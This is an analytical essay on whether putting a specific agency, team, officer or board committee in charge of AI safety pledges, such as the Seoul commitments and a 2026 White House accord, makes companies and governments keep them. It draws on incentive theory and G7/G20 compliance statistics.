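# Does putting a specific body in charge of AI safety make governments and companies keep their commitments?

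## Commitments, responsible bodies and what counts as delivery

Since 2023, governments and the companies that build advanced AI systems have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish what they find and, in extreme cases, withhold a model. The best-known of these promises are voluntary, so breaking one carries no legal penalty. A common proposal for getting safety promises kept is to give each an owner, meaning an agency, internal team, named officer or board committee responsible for carrying out the promise or checking that others do. The evidence on whether owners cause governments and companies to keep more of their promises is easy to misread, partly because people use "delivery" for several different achievements, and partly because the organisations that appoint owners may be the ones that would have kept their promises anyway.

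In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul convened by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first five, the companies promise to assess severe risks, set limits beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses a limit. In the sixth, they promise to adhere to the first five, among other things by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". A company could keep much of this promise to assign roles and resources within a week by creating a job title and a budget line, without changing how it handles a dangerous model.

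### The main sets of pledges

A commitment, or pledge, is a public statement by a government or company that it will do something definite in future. Much of what summits produce is not definite. At the first AI summit, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). In it they resolve to cooperate, encourage companies to be open about their plans and support a network of scientific research. Their closing statement that they look forward to meeting again in 2024 may be the most definite item.

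The White House voluntary commitments, which the US government obtained from companies in 2023 and 2024, come closer to the definition, but their wording is still loose. To score companies on the eight promises, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break them into 30 yes-or-no criteria in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They found one sentence especially vague, and it is the one that comes closest to saying who is responsible. In it, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", meaning the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products.

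Two more sets of commitments date from 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two voluntary promises that companies made in New Delhi in February, to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These have little to do with severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained that dangers such as loss of control over AI were discussed informally but left out of the official outcome. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 Accord). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the accord as one page of voluntary undertakings. The Western Journal's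 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints most of the wording.

| Pledges | Date | Who signed | What they promised | Who delivers or monitors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July and September 2023; July 2024 | Seven companies, then eight more, then Apple | Eight promises, including testing, sharing information, securing models and reporting publicly | Companies' own trust and safety teams, in general terms; no monitor | Wang and colleagues |
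| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Cooperation on identifying risks, on policy and on research | Nobody | UK Government |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Managing severe risks, and publishing a safety framework before the next summit | Whoever each company assigns; no outside monitor | AGORA |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | February 2026 | Global and Indian AI companies | Publishing anonymised data on AI use; testing in under-represented languages | Nobody, in press accounts | Nolan |
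| 2026 Accord | September 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls on models during training and use | Each company's internal team, outside auditor and board committee | The Western Journal |

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy on which AI risks it will measure, what limits it sets and what it will do when a model reaches them.

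The column on who delivers or monitors the commitments fills in over three years. Bletchley named nobody, Seoul dealt with the question in half a sentence, and three of the four undertakings in the 2026 Accord provide for a responsible body or reviewer. New Delhi, seven months before the Accord, does not fit this trend. All of the Accord's bodies and reviewers, however, belong to a company or work for one under contract. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The government is still somewhat involved. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that a federal task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026 to set dates.

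The summits have had a similar gap, with the host changing from one to the next. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) describe an "improvised sequence" that needs a more formal structure. Among other design questions, they examine what format a secretariat could take. They also credit the existing format with securing concrete commitments. They are concerned with keeping the series effective, and do not find that promises lapsed because no body was responsible for them.

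### Four kinds of body, two jobs

A responsible body is an agency, team, committee or named officer that a government or company has formally put in charge of a commitment, or of the safety work the commitment covers.

Government agencies are outside the companies. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, will lead evaluations of early versions of those companies' models before public release. Internal teams are made up of employees who know the models well and whose managers also want to ship them. A named officer is one person, identified by title, whom others can hold to account. The Seoul phrase about "roles" could cover such an officer, but none of the Accord's four undertakings calls for one. A board committee is made up of directors, who supervise the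 chief executive. The Accord asks for an independent committee that receives reports from the teams and auditors below it.

Any of these may do one of two jobs. A delivering body does the promised work itself, such as running the tests or securing the model, while a checking body reviews whether others have done theirs. Which job a body is doing depends on the promise as much as on the organisation. An agency that tests company models is a checking body if the promise is the company's, to release only safe models, and a delivering body if its own government promised the testing. Some bodies do both. Under the Accord, the internal team must make sure that the company's controls are "operating as intended", which is checking, and also that somebody fixes whatever is wrong. If the team makes the repairs itself, it then reviews its own work, which is presumably one reason for adding an outside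 auditor. The auditor also checks, but it works for the company under contract and has no permanent post there.

Delivering commitments and checking them need separate evidence, because we can learn little about one from a study of the other. A delivering body would probably help by ensuring that somebody has the time and skill to do the work, whereas a checking body would help because the people doing the work expect someone to look.

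Neither job by itself gives a body authority, meaning the power to stop, delay or change a decision. A team may have the right to advise on a product launch but no power to delay it. Wang and colleagues counted a company as having an "empowered" trust and safety team if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only two of the 16 companies passed. A well-funded team with no power over a launch could pass this test. The test also relies wholly on what companies choose to publish, so a company with a powerful team would fail if it kept the details private.

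### Four things that pass for delivery

When a company that signed the Seoul commitments says it has delivered on them, it could mean several things. It may have created a structure, such as a safety team with a head and a budget. It may have published a document, its safety framework. It may have taken the promised action, assessing a new model against the company's limits and holding the model back if the risk was too high. Or the risk may have fallen, so that its models are now less likely to cause serious harm.

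Delivery means doing what was promised. For most of the Seoul text, that means carrying out the assessments, setting the limits and making the decisions that follow from them. A team that never assesses a model has not delivered the promised assessments, however many people it employs. Some commitments, though, are promises to publish something or to set something up. The Seoul signatories promised a framework, so publishing one delivers that item. Setting up roles delivers part of the sixth paragraph but none of the first five, and the sixth itself treats the roles as a means of fulfilling those five.

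Keeping a commitment is also different from reducing risk. A company may run every test it promised and miss the danger because the tests were poor. Risk may also fall for reasons unrelated to any pledge, for instance because a model turned out weaker than its makers expected. Anyone who judges a responsible body by accidents avoided is therefore judging it on more than whether commitments were kept.

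Companies can fail to keep their commitments even when a responsible body is in place, as happened in the UK. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a session at Bletchley where heads of government and AI company leaders discussed testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) says that four leading developers agreed during the Bletchley summit to open their systems to tests before release. The UK had an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks) to carry out these tests. Yet in late April 2024, nearly six months later, the news outlet Politico reported that three of the four had still not given the institute the agreed access. This is a single press report, and it does not cover what the developers did afterwards. Nor does it show that the institute was useless, since perhaps none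 of the four would have opened their systems without it.

### Better than what?

That last possibility is the central problem. Saying that a responsible body improves delivery means comparing what happened to a commitment with the body in place to what would have happened without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. If companies with a safety team keep 70 per cent of their promises and would have kept 60 per cent without one, the team has added 10 percentage points. The 70 per cent figure alone is not enough to work out that effect. Nobody can observe the same company both with and without a team at the same time, so researchers have to estimate the 60 per cent, usually from other companies that have no team.

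Those other companies may differ in ways that affect whether they keep their pledges. In an invented example, 100 companies have each made one pledge. Fifty are keen on safety, and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its pledge. The other fifty are reluctant, and each has a 20 per cent chance. Responsible bodies have no effect on these chances, but 40 of the keen companies create one and only 10 of the reluctant companies do.

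| | With a responsible body | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Keen companies | 32 of 40 deliver | 8 of 10 deliver |
| Reluctant companies | 2 of 10 deliver | 8 of 40 deliver |
| All companies | 34 of 50 deliver (68%) | 16 of 50 deliver (32%) |

In the bottom row, responsible bodies appear to more than double the rate of delivery, but within each row above it they make no difference. This misleading correlation is a selection effect, which arises because those already inclined to deliver are also the ones that create responsible bodies.

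The bias can also run the other way and make helpful bodies look harmful. Suppose each body now raises the chance of delivery by 20 points, but 40 of the reluctant companies have one and only 10 of the keen companies do. Then 26 of the 50 companies with a body deliver, compared with 34 of the 50 without one. Bodies might be concentrated in reluctant companies because boards and governments tend to appoint somebody after things have gone wrong.

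In both cases the solution is to compare companies that were equally willing to keep their commitments. Willingness isn't recorded anywhere, but a researcher can try to infer it from evidence such as how a company behaved before it signed anything. Another option is to follow one organisation before and after it puts a body in charge. It is better still to study cases where the body was introduced for reasons unrelated to the organisation's willingness. No study so far appears to have made such a comparison for AI safety commitments.

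Some evidence supports this worry. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed the White House commitments first scored higher on average than the eight that signed two months later. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. The researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. Their finding is about signing a pledge, but the same suspicion applies to appointing an owner. They recommend that signatories report on what they have done, for example after six months, partly to show whether the pledge changed a company's behaviour.

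Pledges to create a body pose a different problem. According to CNA, the Accord's signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. If all six do so on time, an observer could count six companies with responsible bodies and six that kept their promise, and report a perfect match. But the observer would have counted the same event as both cause and result, and would find the same match even if the teams never met. Forming the team does show that the company kept its word on that one item. To learn whether the team helps, the observer needs a result that could have turned out differently with the team in place, such as whether the companies put in place the controls in the Accord's first undertaking, which stop models from breaking into technical systems in ways nobody intended.

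## Theories of why an owner should help, and why it might not

A company is more likely to keep a safety pledge when keeping it is cheap, or when breaking it would be expensive. A responsible body could change either side of that comparison. As an illustration, suppose that a company delivers only when

C < B + qL

Here C is the cost of keeping the company's promise, for example in staff time or a delayed launch. B is the company's own benefit from keeping it, such as a product with fewer faults. The chance that somebody notices a broken promise is q, and L is the loss the company then suffers, perhaps in reputation or contracts. The figures below are hypothetical.

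| Situation | C | B | q | L | B + qL | Delivers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No responsible body | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 8 | No |
| Checking body | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Checking body, fiercer competition | 15 | 4 | 0.4 | 20 | 12 | No |
| Delivering body | 7 | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 8 | Yes |
| Checking body, other staff do less | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 20 | 9 | No |

With no body, the company does not deliver, because the cost of 10 exceeds 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. A checking body that doubles the chance of detection raises the total to 12, so the company delivers. If a rival then announces a launch date, each week of testing becomes more expensive, and the company breaks its pledge even though the checking body works as well as before. A delivering body lowers the cost instead. Its specialists might run the promised tests for 7, and the company would then deliver even though detection is no more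 likely. In the last row, a checking body carries out inspections, but colleagues who used to raise problems now assume the body will catch them. The chance of detection rises only to 0.25, and the company still does not deliver.

Rearranging the condition gives q > (C − B)/L, so the probability of detection must exceed 0.3 when delivery costs 10 and 0.55 when it costs 15. Once the cost reaches 24, even certain detection is not enough to secure delivery.

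The formula leaves out authority. A team that can stop a launch doesn't need to persuade management that keeping a commitment is worthwhile. The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the oldest argument for an owner starts from the fact that a company has more than one.

### Arguments for an owner

In a large organisation, the person who skips a test rarely bears the consequences if the organisation loses a contract over it. The political theorist Thompson (1980) described a similar difficulty in government, known as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He preferred to judge each person by what they had contributed and whether they could have acted otherwise, and rejected the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively.

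When many people contribute to an outcome, each can also excuse themselves more easily. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers the official who says that somebody else would have done the same thing. If one person may use this excuse, so may all the others, and then nobody is responsible. He adds that people can assign responsibility more easily for a narrowly described outcome. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but possible to name the manager who neglected the usual drilling precautions. By the same reasoning, outsiders can more easily hold a company to a promise to test each model before release than to a promise to manage severe risks.

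In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) proposes appointing overseers, named people whose job is to monitor how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, where its structure could lead to disaster. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. Thompson wants new posts for this because adding the duty to existing jobs would not be enough. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem that arises because so many are involved.

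If he is right, companies should keep pledges with a named owner more often than equally difficult pledges that belong to the company as a whole. The gap should be widest where the work crosses several departments. Naming an owner who already has a full-time job should make little difference. His overseers are more like a body that checks whether pledges are kept than one that carries them out, so his argument gives less support for a team that only runs the tests.

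Another argument for an owner concerns promises that people make sincerely but later have reason to drop, which economists call time-inconsistent. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, give the example of a high carbon tax. A government sets the tax so that firms will invest in low-carbon technology. Once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices and help itself win the next election. Firms expect this, which discourages them from investing.

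One way to make commitments more credible is to give the decision to someone who does not face election. Majone (1996), in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, presented the credibility problem as a reason for democracies to have "non-majoritarian institutions", such as independent regulators, whose members do not answer directly to voters. Majone (2000) then applied the argument to the European Commission. He thought that growing political control was making the Commission's commitments less credible, and wanted it to delegate more power to independent agencies. Such delegation weakens democratic control, and Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, proposed to address this by making regulators more accountable rather than less independent.

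Majone wrote about governments, but AI companies face much the same temptation. Suppose a company signs a pledge expecting delivery to cost 6. With no responsible body, the right-hand side of the formula is 8, so the company intends to keep the pledge. By the time its model is ready, a rival has launched and the cost has risen to 15, so the company now has reason to break it. A body that could hold the model back would prevent this, but only if management found it harder to overrule the body than to break the pledge. Otherwise management could overrule the body and break the pledge anyway. A chief executive can usually dissolve an internal team quickly, whereas a government that wants to abolish an agency set up by statute normally has to pass a law.

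This argument implies that responsible bodies will make little difference to promises that are easy to keep and the most difference to promises that become hard to keep after signing. It also implies that a body management can freely overrule will fail just when the company needs it. Companies might also weaken or dissolve a body shortly before a decision in which keeping a promise would be hard.

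A simpler argument for an owner is that it has more time and skill for the job. *The Politician and the Judge*, an economic analysis of delegation in democracies, argues that representatives specialise in public decisions, so they are more likely than the average citizen to have the information and experience to decide well. They also have more reason to try, since a lone citizen has almost no chance of affecting policy and is tempted to leave the effort to others. Engineers are in a similar position to that citizen when safety testing is everybody's job, because each has other work to finish and an extra hour from any one of them makes little difference.

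It is less clear whether the specialist should also make the decisions. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2003) argues that elected politicians are preferable to unelected officials when a task needs effort more than technical ability, when the public's preferences may change, when time-inconsistency is not an issue, and when no small but powerful group has a large stake in the result. Officials seem better suited to testing AI models, because the work is highly technical and a few rich companies have a large stake in the results. But nobody knows what level of risk the public will accept in five years, which is a reason to leave decisions to politicians. These criteria therefore support having officials run the tests more clearly than they support letting them set the limits.

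If time and skill are what matter, a body responsible for delivering commitments should produce quicker and better tests, and the improvement should grow with its staff and budget. It should appear even when nobody outside is watching. A body with one title and no staff should achieve nothing.

### Measurable work and conflicting goals

A responsible body usually has several tasks, and outsiders can see some of them better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled how this affects incentives. In their best-known example, if schools pay teachers by pupils' test scores, teachers may put more effort into teaching the basic skills that the tests measure and less into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

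In a simple version of the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, in amounts t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost K(t₁ + t₂) that depends only on the total. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for an extra unit of effort on each. The worker will do some of both tasks only if a₁ = a₂, because otherwise they would put all their effort into the better-paid one. If nobody can measure the second task, the employer can't reward it, so a₂ = 0. To keep the worker from abandoning it, the employer has to set a₁ = 0 as well and pay a fixed wage. This solution relies on people being willing to do some work without a bonus, which the model assumes.

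Effort on one task need not come wholly at the expense of the other. For the general case they derive the best reward for the measurable task:

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂K₁₂/K₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(K₁₁ − K₁₂²/K₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the error in the measurement. K₁₁ and K₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. The important term, K₁₂, measures how effort on one task affects the burden of the other. The best reward is smaller when the tasks compete (K₁₂ is positive) and larger when doing one makes the other easier (K₁₂ is negative).

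Observers can easily see whether an AI company published its safety framework on time, but not whether it searched patiently for dangerous abilities. If the same few people do both, praise for publishing could lead them to neglect the search. Praise could also help the search if writing the framework forces them to plan their tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task without measuring it, by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. By this reasoning, a company worried about its safety testing could stop paying bonuses for early launches.

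The same paper contains an argument for an owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical workers and a long list of small tasks, and prove that the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task. A worker whose pay depends on an imperfect measure bears risk, and the employer has to compensate them for it. If two workers share a task, the employer pays for that risk twice. One worker should take the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter workload, and the other should take the rest.

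That supports a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launches. However, the proof compares one owner with two, so it doesn't show whether one owner is better than none. It also assumes that an employer can divide tasks freely, and the economists concede that a worker cannot always separate quality from output. Much of a model's safety may depend on how engineers train it, in which case a separate team would get involved too late.

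Government agencies have the same trouble, with weaker tools for correcting it. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that an agency with several goals will neglect those that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. Lawmakers can call an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing or cut its budget, but they have to judge the agency by what they can see. Even an agency that shares the lawmakers' goals can neglect some of them, because lawmakers can't be sure it shares them and so reward visible results. An agency that had to attract AI investment as well as test AI models could measure the investment, but would have no comparable figure for the accidents it prevented.

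*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) offers some support for the general claim. It covers a broad set of US federal agencies and finds that those with more programmes perform worse. The likely reason is that they more often have to both support and restrain the same people or firms. But the study compares existing agencies, so the result may also reflect lawmakers giving the most programmes to the agencies with the hardest work.

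The obvious way to fix an agency with competing missions is to split it, as the US Congress did with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But the two new agencies may fail to coordinate. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) makes this objection with a formal model, in which one body with competing missions can do better than two when the tasks depend on each other.

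Biber also discusses having one agency watch another. An "agency as lobbyist" can only comment, while an "agency as regulator" can block a decision. Under the US Endangered Species Act, for example, other agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to make sure their projects won't drive a species to extinction, and citizens can sue if the reviews look inadequate. He thinks this kind of regulation is probably the most effective way to make an agency take a neglected goal seriously, especially when citizens can sue. But the Service has sometimes given in to political pressure.

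These incentive arguments imply that companies and governments will more often keep promises to produce a document by a set date than promises about the quality of work that outsiders cannot see. Giving a body numerical targets should widen this gap. Bodies that can veto decisions should achieve more than those that can only comment, though with more delay and litigation.

### Bodies for show, captured bodies and scapegoats

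Incentive theories assume that somebody wants the responsible body to succeed, but the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often set up departments and procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Following the procedures strictly would get in the way of the work, so managers let daily practice diverge from them and discourage close inspection, which is known as decoupling. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a variant in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), in which people faithfully carry out a policy that does little to achieve its stated purpose.

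If decoupling of the older kind were happening, companies would create safety bodies soon after a scandal or a summit, the bodies would look much alike, and launches would go ahead on the same dates with the same tests as before. A new body could even do harm if journalists and officials saw it and stopped asking questions, which would lower q. Bromley and Powell's variant is harder to detect, because a company that keeps its promises without reducing the risk still gets a full score for delivery.

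A body that starts out sincere can also come to serve the companies it oversees, which political economists call capture. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic argument that industries obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery because, as Thompson observes, regulators who hope for a job in the industry are less likely to make independent judgements. Members of an internal safety team have a similar conflict of interest if their shares gain value with each successful launch.

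A body that checks AI companies can become lenient because it has conflicting goals or because the companies have captured it. A body with conflicting goals should neglect what is hard to measure, while a captured body should also overlook plain breaches, especially by companies its staff hope to join. If the body raises no objections, that proves neither problem, since the companies may have behaved well. To tell which explanation is right, someone else has to examine the same models and find out what the body missed.

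A more cynical explanation is that owners exist to take the blame. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood described how people in public office arrange organisations partly to protect themselves, for instance by delegating work that is likely to go wrong. A chief executive could use a safety officer in the same way. Suppose the company in the illustration has its checking body, so q is 0.4, but can now blame any failure on its safety officer. If that cuts the company's loss from 20 to 12, the right-hand side falls from 12 to 8.8, and a company facing a cost of 10 stops delivering.

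Hood's and Thompson's accounts both predict a named person in charge, but they differ over what else that person gets. A post meant to improve delivery, as in Thompson's account, would come with information and the power to change things. A post meant to absorb blame, as in Hood's, would come with little more than a title, and after a failure the officer would leave while the decisions that caused it stayed in place. Thompson sees a version of this risk too. He writes that when a leader publicly "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers few consequences and the search for others who contributed often stops there.

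### Six hypotheses

These theories differ on motives, but they imply similar conditions under which an owner should help. Each condition in the table is a hypothesis, and the last column gives a finding that would count against it.

| Condition | Why it should matter | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A body that only advises leaves the choice with people who want to launch | Advisory bodies do equally well when delivery becomes expensive |
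| Budget for staff, time and computing | A title does not make the work cheaper | Bodies with few staff deliver as much as well-funded ones |
| Information about models and decisions before launch | Nobody can check what they cannot see | Early access makes no difference to what a body finds or changes |
| Independence from those whose work it checks | Pay, job prospects and the threat of closure all encourage leniency | Bodies that management can dissolve hold firm under competition |
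| A precise pledge | People cannot assign or check a vague promise | Owners improve the delivery of vague pledges as much as that of precise ones |
| Someone outside the body to report to | A finding matters only if somebody can act on it | Bodies whose findings go nowhere change as much behaviour |

Some of these conditions conflict. Thompson points out that overseers learn how an organisation really works largely by spending years inside it and befriending colleagues, which is also how they lose their independence. Authority also has drawbacks. Biber recounts a dispute over dredging for the port of Oakland in California, where several agencies had a veto and each pursued a single aim. Years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether the work could go ahead. A safety body with a veto might ensure that its company keeps its pledges and still make poor decisions about everything else.

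Strength in one condition also cannot always make up for weakness in another, because the formula multiplies q by L. If nobody can impose a loss on the company, L is zero, and a checking body that raises the chance of detection from 0.2 to 1 gives the company no more reason to deliver.

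## Statistical studies of G7 and G20 summit commitments

If putting a specific body in charge helps, governments should keep promises that name one more often than promises that don't. The largest collection of data on this comes from the University of Toronto, where researchers have scored how well governments keep their G7 summit promises every year since 1996. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, with the European Union also taking part, and was called the G8 while Russia was a member. Since 2008 the researchers have also scored promises made by the G20, which includes countries such as China, India and Brazil. Most of the promises concern subjects such as trade, health and climate change, and only a handful concern AI.

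### From communiqué to score

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out the rules. Researchers first identify the commitments in the summit documents. A commitment has to be public, collective, precise, politically binding and about the future. Leaders who "pledge" something have usually made a commitment, while leaders who "welcome" or "urge" something have not. One sentence can contain several commitments. For example, a pledge to import less energy by conserving it and by developing alternative sources counts as two.

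A summit often produces more than 100 commitments, so the researchers check a smaller set, lately about 20. They look for important promises that together represent the summit, and may also prefer ones that governments can act on within a year and that can be checked against reliable information. This is sensible given their limited time, but the sample isn't random and probably over-represents promises that are easy to check.

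For each promise, every member then gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for work in progress or −1 for failure. The researchers average the scores and often convert the result to a percentage:

percentage = 100 × (average score + 1) / 2

In the manual's worked example, seven of nine members comply fully, one complies partly and one fails. The average score is 0.67, which converts to 83.5 per cent. This percentage differs from the share of promises kept because partial compliance counts as half. A summit would score 50 per cent if every government started work on every promise and finished none.

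Full marks can also be fairly easy to get. In 2024, G7 leaders promised to work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required four "strong actions" for the full score of +1, such as funding research into how AI will change work or teaching children about AI at school. At least some of the action had to concern inclusion, but a government did not have to show that any worker's opportunities had improved.

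Under the Global Governance Program's rules, a government can also get credit for fulfilling a commitment by chance rather than because it made the promise.

Two other scoring rules could make responsible bodies look more useful than they are. The first counts assigning a promise to a named official, or creating a new office, as an action towards compliance, so a government can gain credit before that official or office has done anything. Under the second, analysts give −1 when a thorough search finds no evidence either way, so a body that publishes regular reports could raise its government's score just by giving analysts evidence to find.

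### How the data record a named body

The researchers also code each promise for compliance catalysts, their term for wording that specifies how to carry out a promise. They have identified more than 20 kinds, including deadlines and sums of money, and mark each as present or absent. Several kinds, including these four, concern bodies or officials.

| Catalyst | What the promise refers to | Example |
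|---|---|---|
| Specified agent | A particular organisation, country, initiative or class of organisations through which members will work | The Gates Foundation |
| Institutional body | An institution that the summit group itself created for the subject | The Gleneagles Dialogue on Climate Change |
| Core international organization | The main separate organisation for the subject | The World Health Organization (WHO) for health |
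| Ministers | A group of ministers | The members' energy ministers |

The categories "specified agent" and "institutional body" overlap, and the manual gives the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as an example of both. If coders mark a promise for both, it will be hard to tell statistically which one matters.

A more serious difficulty is that the catalysts are features of a commitment's wording, which may not show who is responsible for carrying it out. A commitment can mention the WHO without putting it in charge of Italy's health budget. Even if no body is named, a capable official in each government may still be responsible, or a unit in the leader's office that follows up on commitments. The catalysts also don't cover whether the named body has staff, money or the power to stop anything, so studies can't use them to test the conditions under which theorists expect putting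 someone in charge to help.

### Does naming a body go with better compliance?

The most direct test is a regression, which estimates how compliance varies with one catalyst while holding the others constant. Bracht and Nguyen (2018) report several regressions for the G7 in *Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts, N = 477*, using 243 observations that they derived from the original 477. Their companion table, *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts, N = 151*, does the same for the G20 with 59 observations. They ran more than one version of each analysis, so some cells in the table below hold two estimates.

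| Catalyst | G7 estimate | G7 squared term | G20 estimate | G20 squared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified agent | +0.59, +0.58 | −0.77, −0.76 | −0.20, −0.18 | None |
| Institutional body | −0.04, −0.04 | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Core international organization | −0.76, −0.80 | +0.90, +0.93 | +0.36 | −0.55 |
| Ministers | +0.10, +0.05 | None | Not reported | Not reported |

At first sight, G7 members comply better with promises that name an agent and worse with those that name a core international organisation. Naming an institutional body seems to make no difference. This weakens the case for putting a specific body in charge of promises, because naming an institutional body is the catalyst most like doing that.

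The evidence is weaker than the size of the estimates suggests. Both estimates for a specified agent are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in ten if there were no real relationship. The regressions include so many catalysts that one or two might reach this level by chance. For core organisations, one estimate is significant at the 10 per cent level and the other at the 1 per cent level. The estimates for institutional bodies and ministers are not significant.

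An estimate near zero doesn't rule out an effect either. The 95 per cent confidence interval for an institutional body, calculated from the published figures, runs from roughly −0.24 to +0.16. If the outcome is on the usual scale from −1 to +1, having a body could be associated with compliance anywhere from 12 percentage points lower to 8 points higher. This study could easily have missed a benefit of 5 points, which would be well worth having.

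The squared terms cause more trouble. Taking the first estimate listed in each case, the predicted contribution of a specified agent is

0.589x − 0.765x²

where x is the value of the catalyst. If x could only be 0 or 1, it would always equal its own square and no regression could separate the two terms. Bracht and Nguyen's transformation of the data must therefore have produced values in between, perhaps by averaging groups of promises, although the table doesn't explain it. With these numbers, the contribution peaks at about +0.11 when x is near 0.4, and then falls. At x = 1 it is −0.18. For a core organisation, the same calculation gives a low of −0.16 and then a rise to +0.14 at x = 1.

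The headline results of +0.58 and −0.8 are incomplete without the squared terms. If a value of 1 means that the catalyst is fully present, including those terms reverses both results, so that naming an agent goes with lower compliance and naming a core organisation goes with higher compliance.

The G20 results are again the opposite. Promises that specify an agent have lower compliance, and the core organisation variable has a positive linear term and a negative squared term. Bracht and Nguyen also find a very large positive effect, about +1.5, when a G20 promise has both an agent and a deadline more than a year away. This estimate is hard to believe, because in the first version of their model a promise with both features fully present would have a predicted score of about 1.65, on a scale that stops at 1. Probably very few of the promises had both, and the model is extrapolating from those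 few.

### The case for naming a core organisation

Kirton and Cormier (2015), in *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments*, gave leaders firmer advice, recommending that climate promises contain a one-year timetable and, "above all", refer to a core multilateral organisation.

This advice rests on earlier, smaller studies that the same paper summarises. Two of them covered 30 and 35 health promises. In both, compliance was higher when a promise mentioned the WHO and lower when it mentioned another international organisation. A third study covered 39 climate promises, with the secretariat of the UN climate convention as the core organisation. When a promise mentioned the secretariat, Canada complied more and the United States complied less. Canada also complied less when a promise specified an agent.

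The simplest explanation is that this does not conflict with Bracht and Nguyen, because their squared term makes the overall effect of a core organisation slightly positive when the catalyst is fully present. The effect may also differ between organisations. Health ministries may find the WHO easy to work through, whereas trade ministries that rely on the World Trade Organization need the agreement of many other governments, and an analysis that covers all subjects would mix the two. Chance could also explain much of the discrepancy, since a researcher who tests 20 catalysts on 30 commitments is likely to find a few that seem to matter.

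The climate result is the hardest to reconcile with the advice. If the same wording in the same commitments is associated with better compliance by Canada and worse compliance by the United States, differences between the two governments are a more likely explanation than the wording.

Kirton and Cormier's own regressions address the question more directly because they examine what institutions did. They use about 2,765 compliance scores for individual members to study meetings of the relevant ministers between summits and the G7's accountability mechanism, which formally monitors whether members keep their promises. Neither had a clear effect alone. Where the mechanism was in place, though, ministerial meetings were associated with a rise of two or three percentage points in the likelihood of compliance. This fits the idea that a body achieves more when it has somebody to report to.

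The rise for promises on sustainable development was 25 points, but it was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the model as a whole was not significant even at that level. The G7 also introduced its mechanism partway through the period, so other changes at about the same time could have produced the pattern.

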